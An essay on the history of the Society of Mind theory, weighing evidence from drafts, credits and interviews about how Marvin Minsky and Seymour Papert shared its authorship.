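Papert also doubted Piaget's theory of stages, which he called the least powerful part of Piaget's work. In that theory, a child who has learned conservation is typically at the stage of "concrete operations" and reaches "formal operations" several years later. In Papert's model, the height and width agents stay in place and their conflicts are kept under control, so the child does not have to replace one kind of thinking with a better one. Minsky provided evidence for this when he observed that most adults also think the taller jar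 has more water if they have not seen where the water came from. The old judgment seems to survive in people who learned conservation long ago.

Papert's main example against Piaget's stages was a task with coloured beads. Children around the world learn conservation by about seven, but cannot systematically make every possible combination of colours until they are eleven or twelve. Piaget put the two abilities in different stages. Papert thought the second came later because children had so little experience of systematic procedures, and predicted that programming would close the gap and might reverse it. Researchers had found the same order in more than a hundred societies, but that did not test this prediction, which was about what would happen once computers became part of children's daily lives.

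In *The Children's Machine*, Papert (1993) still valued the description of concrete thinking in Piaget's account of the stages, but objected to treating such thinking as a mere step towards abstract thought. He argued that abstract principles are often tools for improving concrete thinking. This resembles his explanation of conservation, in which the child advances by making better use of simple, practical judgments.

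These connections strengthen the case that the explanation was originally Papert's. Papert related the cancelling of height and width to *groupements*, a technical idea from Piaget, with whom he had worked. Minsky described the same mechanism without mentioning *groupements* and named the principle behind it after Papert.

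## Evidence from drafts, credits and recollections

Conservation takes up only a few pages of *The Society of Mind*. The best early evidence about Papert's share in the rest is the book he and Minsky tried to write together in the mid-1970s. They never published it, but both discussed the theory's early history with Singh, an MIT doctoral student who worked with Minsky, and gave him some of the drafts. Singh lists Minsky and Papert as joint authors, dates the material 24 October 1976, and quotes about a paragraph of it.

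### The joint draft

In that paragraph, Minsky and Papert called the mind "a community of 'agents'". Each agent has limited powers and can communicate only with certain others, and "none of the Agents, by itself, has significant intelligence". The mind's powers emerge from their interactions. Even seeing a picture, or remembering having seen it, might take a dozen agents or many more. Some agents hold useful knowledge, and others hold strategies for dealing with other agents. Some carry warnings or encouragement about how the work is going, and some censor other agents to keep them from "thinking forbidden thoughts".

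This goes further than the laboratory's reports, which compared programs to human specialists. By 1976 Minsky and Papert had given up, at least in principle, the idea that the parts were themselves intelligent.

Minsky and Papert had not fully given up the comparison with people, and in the draft they also called agents "sub-persons". Everyone knows what it is like to argue with oneself, and they promised to show that "these discussions really happen" between participants who really exist. But something that can hold a discussion is hardly a simple process. In the *Glossary and Bibliography* at the end of the 1986 book, Minsky dismissed the idea of a person inside the person as "unproductive and paradoxical".

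The mixture fits the reason Minsky gave in 1986 for abandoning the draft, that "the ideas were not mature enough". In *Producing The Society of Mind*, one of a series of interviews recorded in January 2011, he described another difficulty, that he could not organise so many ideas into "a nice story that had a plot". He eventually wrote some three hundred short essays, each pointing to a few others. He was describing his own attempts, but a joint book on the same material would have had the same problem.

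Minsky dated both the attempt at a joint book and its end to the middle 1970s. He and Papert probably gave it up more gradually, because Minsky was still describing the theory as joint work in progress in August 1977, and in *Mindstorms* (1980) Papert was still promising a joint book.

The draft is good evidence that both men shared the central claim by 1976. It can't show which of them thought of the claim or wrote the sentences, and Singh chose what to quote.

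### Agents and Actors

At about the same time, Carl Hewitt was developing a similar-looking idea. The laboratory had used his language PLANNER for its vision programs. His Actors are programs that run at the same time and solve problems by sending one another messages. In a 1976 memo that Singh quotes, Hewitt reported that he could now do without much of the complicated machinery that earlier languages used to control what a program did next. He thought ordinary message-passing was a better foundation for getting expert modules to cooperate.

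Message-passing works only if the receiver can interpret the message, and according to Singh, most agents in Minsky and Papert's theory cannot. If Builder and Add were Actors, Builder might send Add a message naming a block and a place to put it. In the Society of Mind, Builder only switches Add on, and Add's connections to other agents determine what happens next.

In *ONR Final Report 1988*, written for the US Navy's research office, Minsky (1988) used the term "exploitation" for one agency learning to use another for its effects without knowing how the other produces them. Other agencies have to manage the specialists, which would otherwise compete for the same limited resources. The managers cannot follow the details below them either, so they work from summaries.

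Singh attributes the objection to message-passing to both men but does not quote either making it. The best support from the time is the abstract of Minsky's conference paper *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology* (1977), which describes a theory "being developed in collaboration with Seymour Papert" in which each agent is very simple. According to the abstract, the paper is about how that simplicity affects communication within a mind. So the simplicity of agents was part of the joint theory. The detailed account of how such agents cooperate may be mostly Minsky's, since it appears in work he published alone. The agents that carry warnings and encouragement in the 1976 draft are also rather closer to Actors than his later agents are.

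### Minsky's credits to Papert

In his paper on frames, which are packages of knowledge about familiar situations, Minsky (1974) wrote that theories in AI and psychology had mostly used pieces that were too small and unstructured. As one response, he mentioned a 1972 proposal by "Papert and myself" to divide up knowledge. He did not yet call the theory the Society of Mind.

Singh quotes a passage containing the name, and his reference list identifies the source as the 1977 paper. Minsky described the paper as partly a sequel to the one on frames and partly "speculations about the brain" that depended on a theory he was pursuing with Papert. He wrote of "that theory, which we call 'The Society of Minds'", with "Minds" in the plural. He and Papert were trying to combine several kinds of psychology with ideas from AI, and "Freud and Piaget play important roles".

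This is the strongest of the credits because Minsky wrote it while he and Papert were still collaborating, in a paper published under his name alone, and he had no need to share credit for the theory. He also distinguished the joint theory from his own speculations about how a brain might carry it out, which he didn't do in most of his later accounts.

Minsky wrote that "Papert and I" were combining ideas from Piaget and Freud, so the two influences cannot be divided neatly between the two men. Papert had worked with Piaget, and Minsky often returned to Freud, but Papert also speculated about Freud in his explanation of conservation.

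In the postscript to the 1986 book, Minsky wrote that the results of his and Papert's attempt to write a book together had "shaped many earlier sections". "Earlier" could mean nearer the front of the book or written first. Either way, he was crediting Papert with part of the book's contents, well beyond Papert's Principle.

Minsky later continued to describe the theory as shared with Papert and the book as his own. In *Smart Machines*, first published in 1995, he referred to the problem "I tried to solve in my book", and then to "what Seymour and I called the society-of-mind theory". In *Seymour Papert's theory of constructivism*, another of the 2011 interviews, he said that the two of them had worked on earlier versions for "maybe 10 years".

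These statements are consistent over more than thirty years, but they all come from one man, who could have been repeating himself. They are stronger evidence because they reduced his own credit.

Minsky also gave a reason why nobody can now separate his and Papert's contributions to the theory more finely. He said in *Collaborations in my career* that he and Papert "thought very similarly". He had found the same with McCarthy, with whom he needed to exchange only a few words when something important came up. He wrote in *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition*, a 1983 preface to the laboratory's early memos, that people there seldom wrote down what they understood best, because they could explain it in a few moments. He wrote the frames paper only because he met someone who disliked the idea, after everyone else had told him it was obvious.

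### What Minsky developed alone

The clearest case is the K-line, an agent from Minsky's 1980 paper. It partly restores an earlier state of mind. When someone solves a problem, a K-line connects to a set of the agents active at the time. Singh points out that this set may include agents involved in false starts and in discovering what went wrong, so the K-line can preserve more than the solution.

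In the glossary, Minsky wrote that he first described the idea in "my essay". In the annotated list *Selected Publications of Marvin Minsky*, he called the 1977 paper a precursor of K-lines and pronomes, agents that keep track of roles such as who performed an action and what caused it. This fits his 1977 account, in which he treated the society as joint work and the brain mechanisms as his own.

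K-lines still depend on the joint theory. A K-line switches on agents rather than storing a description of an event, so it needs a society of agents to work. In a passage Singh quotes from the 1980 paper, Minsky asked readers to imagine the mind as a society before he explained what a partial mental state could be.

Other ideas are harder to assign. Censors appear in the joint draft of 1976. *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* (Minsky, 1980) used them in a theory of humour, which started from Freud's view that jokes get forbidden thoughts past the mind's censors. In the 1986 glossary Minsky traced the idea to Freud and his own discussion of it to the paper on jokes. Neither reference leads to the draft with Papert. Minsky may well have brought censors to that draft, but the published references make them look more like his alone than they were.

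The principle Minsky called noncompromise holds that when two agencies conflict, it may be better to ignore both and let an independent one decide. Papert's explanation of conservation in *Mindstorms* works this way, with history deciding when height and width conflict, but Minsky's glossary entry for the principle does not mention Papert.

| Idea | Early appearance | Whose name is on it |
|---|---|---|
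| Simple agents that communicate only with certain others | Joint draft, 1976 | Minsky and Papert |
| Censors | Joint draft, 1976 | Both, then Minsky alone from 1980 |
| A third agent decides when two conflict | *Mindstorms*, 1980 | Papert, as an example of joint work |
| Pronomes | Forerunner in Minsky's paper of 1977 | Minsky |
| K-lines | Forerunner in 1977, full theory in 1980 | Minsky |

### How the two men parted

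In *Seymour Papert goes in a different direction*, Minsky said that he and Papert had realised a mind with so many resources would need "administrative theories" of how to manage them, so that no single one took over. Minsky kept working on that, but in the early 1970s Papert decided that they had to find out whether the theories were true. He began training people to work with children and observe how they learned. The two men no longer worked together all the time, though neither described a quarrel.

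Minsky said only that he and Papert were "more separate" in the early 1970s, so they could still have written a joint draft in 1976. Papert's work on Logo had begun in the late 1960s and overlapped with the joint work for years before displacing it. By Minsky's account, Papert had "less and less time" for the basic theory as Logo succeeded.

Papert gave a similar explanation of his change of direction. When Levenson asked him in *Sunday Interview* how he came to work on children's education, Papert, then 68, said that he had been "looking at computers as a way to understand the mind" when he came to MIT. He described the turning point as having a whole computer to himself for as long as he liked, which gave him "a surge of intellectual power". Minsky remembered a wish to test their theories, and Papert could have had both motives.

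It is less clear how much of Papert's later work tested the Society of Mind. Lawler's study of his daughter's arithmetic came out of Papert's group and bore directly on the theory. Much of the rest aimed to change schools. In *Seymour Papert's little scientists*, Minsky recalled a hope that each group of trained teachers would train more, until there were thousands of such groups. Instead, ten teachers might train nine others, who trained seven or eight. He still spoke of his work and Papert's as parts of one project that he hoped would "come together again".

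Minsky meanwhile developed the book's chapters, partly through a course he taught every year. In *The Society of Mind theory developed from teaching*, he said that he lectured on the current state of the ideas, set papers instead of exams, and spent almost a decade getting people to do thought experiments. He placed this in the early years of MIT's Media Lab, but the lab opened in 1985 and the book came out the next year, so much of the teaching must have happened earlier. If it went on for anything like a decade, Minsky and his students reworked the theory for years after the joint draft, and Papert's part in the book's final form was probably small.

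### What Papert wrote about the theory

Papert left far fewer statements about the theory than Minsky did. Besides the footnote in *Mindstorms*, he compared the theory with Piaget's in a 1988 essay and told Schultz that he and Minsky had worked on it together. He did not claim any particular idea as his own or complain about the credit he received in these statements.

In *One AI or Many?*, also from 1988, Papert argued against looking for one universal mechanism of thought. He criticised Allen Newell for seeking it in systems of rules, and the connectionists for seeking it in networks of simulated neurons. He expected to learn more from "the differences, rather than the sameness, of kinds of knowing". This view is very close to the Society of Mind, but he never named the theory in the essay.

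His technical argument is also close to it. He discussed a network that had learned to tell whether two inputs, each a one or a zero, were different. This task combines two smaller ones, recognising one-zero and recognising zero-one, each of which is much easier to learn separately. In *Perceptrons*, he and Minsky had proved that in certain situations, combining tasks in one network can multiply the difficulty by an arbitrarily large factor. Papert compared this to the way people put different activities in different rooms because doing everything everywhere is untidy.

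In his Navy report of the same year, Minsky also predicted that different tasks would interfere with one another in a single network, and more so as the network grew. He connected this with the Society of Mind, in which specialised agencies stay largely separate. Papert used the argument to call for more rigorous study of what networks can do. The two men were still working closely enough to write a new chapter for *Perceptrons* together, so Papert is unlikely to have missed the connection.

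Three years later, Papert (1991), in *Seymour Papert Presentation, NECC June 1991*, told an audience of educators how ants form a line between their nest and food, although no ant has any concept of a line. Ants wander at random, and an ant carrying food leaves a chemical trail that others tend to follow. His student Mitchel Resnick had reproduced such behaviour with a thousand simulated creatures, each following very simple rules. Papert presented this as an example of a new trend in AI towards "emergence". He and Minsky had used the same idea to describe the mind in 1976, but in the surviving transcript he mentions Minsky only as his co-author on *Perceptrons*. The recording has a gap, so he may have said more.

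Papert may have left the theory out of these two texts because he regarded it as Minsky's subject by then, or because he thought it would distract from his argument. He did discuss it in the other 1988 essay. The omission therefore does not show that he had little part in the theory or had lost faith in it.

### When the theory began

Minsky traced the theory's beginnings to the 1960s, while Singh dated them to the early 1970s and added that the theory still had no name in 1974. A biography by the Academy of Achievement also gives the early 1970s. It dates the book to 1985, as does the National Space Society's biography, so the two biographies may share a source and should not count as independent support.

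Minsky dated the theory's origin to the early 1970s in his Navy report. But he was explaining what the Navy had paid for over the years, so he had a reason to start the story when the funding began. He also misdated his own book to 1987, and in 1983 he had warned readers that his memory was "as treacherous as anyone's". Papert was no more reliable about dates. In 1991 he placed *Perceptrons* in "about 1972", three years late.

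In 2011 Minsky remembered "maybe 10 years" of joint work with Papert. If that work ended with the 1976 draft, it would have begun in about 1966, the year of Papert's summer vision project. If it ended when Papert turned his attention to children in the early 1970s, it would have begun before he arrived at MIT or very soon after. The first reading fits the other evidence better.

Minsky and Papert most likely encountered the problem in the 1960s, began to treat the answer as a theory of mind in the early 1970s, and named it between 1974 and 1977. Papert was at MIT throughout, so dating the theory's start to either the 1960s or the early 1970s would not rule out his involvement.

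### Why Minsky's name often stands alone

Some recent writers credit only Minsky. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023), by Mingchen Zhuge and colleagues, describes groups of AI models that solve problems by interviewing one another. Its abstract refers to "Minsky's 'society of mind'" and does not mention Papert, although the paper's title begins with *Mindstorms*, the name of his best-known book.

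The usual reason is probably that writers who want a source for the phrase cite the book, since the joint draft is unpublished and the title of the 1977 paper doesn't suggest a connection with the theory. The book has one author on its cover, and Papert is thanked for the joint work in a postscript. Because the book came out in 1986 and the paperback in 1988, the phrase can also seem to date from the 1980s, although it is about a decade older than the book.

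Even Singh, who had read the drafts and interviewed both men, referred in his abstract to "Marvin Minsky's Society of Mind theory." He also wrote that Minsky "introduces the term agent" for the simplest members of the society, but three pages later he quoted Minsky and Papert jointly using the term in 1976.
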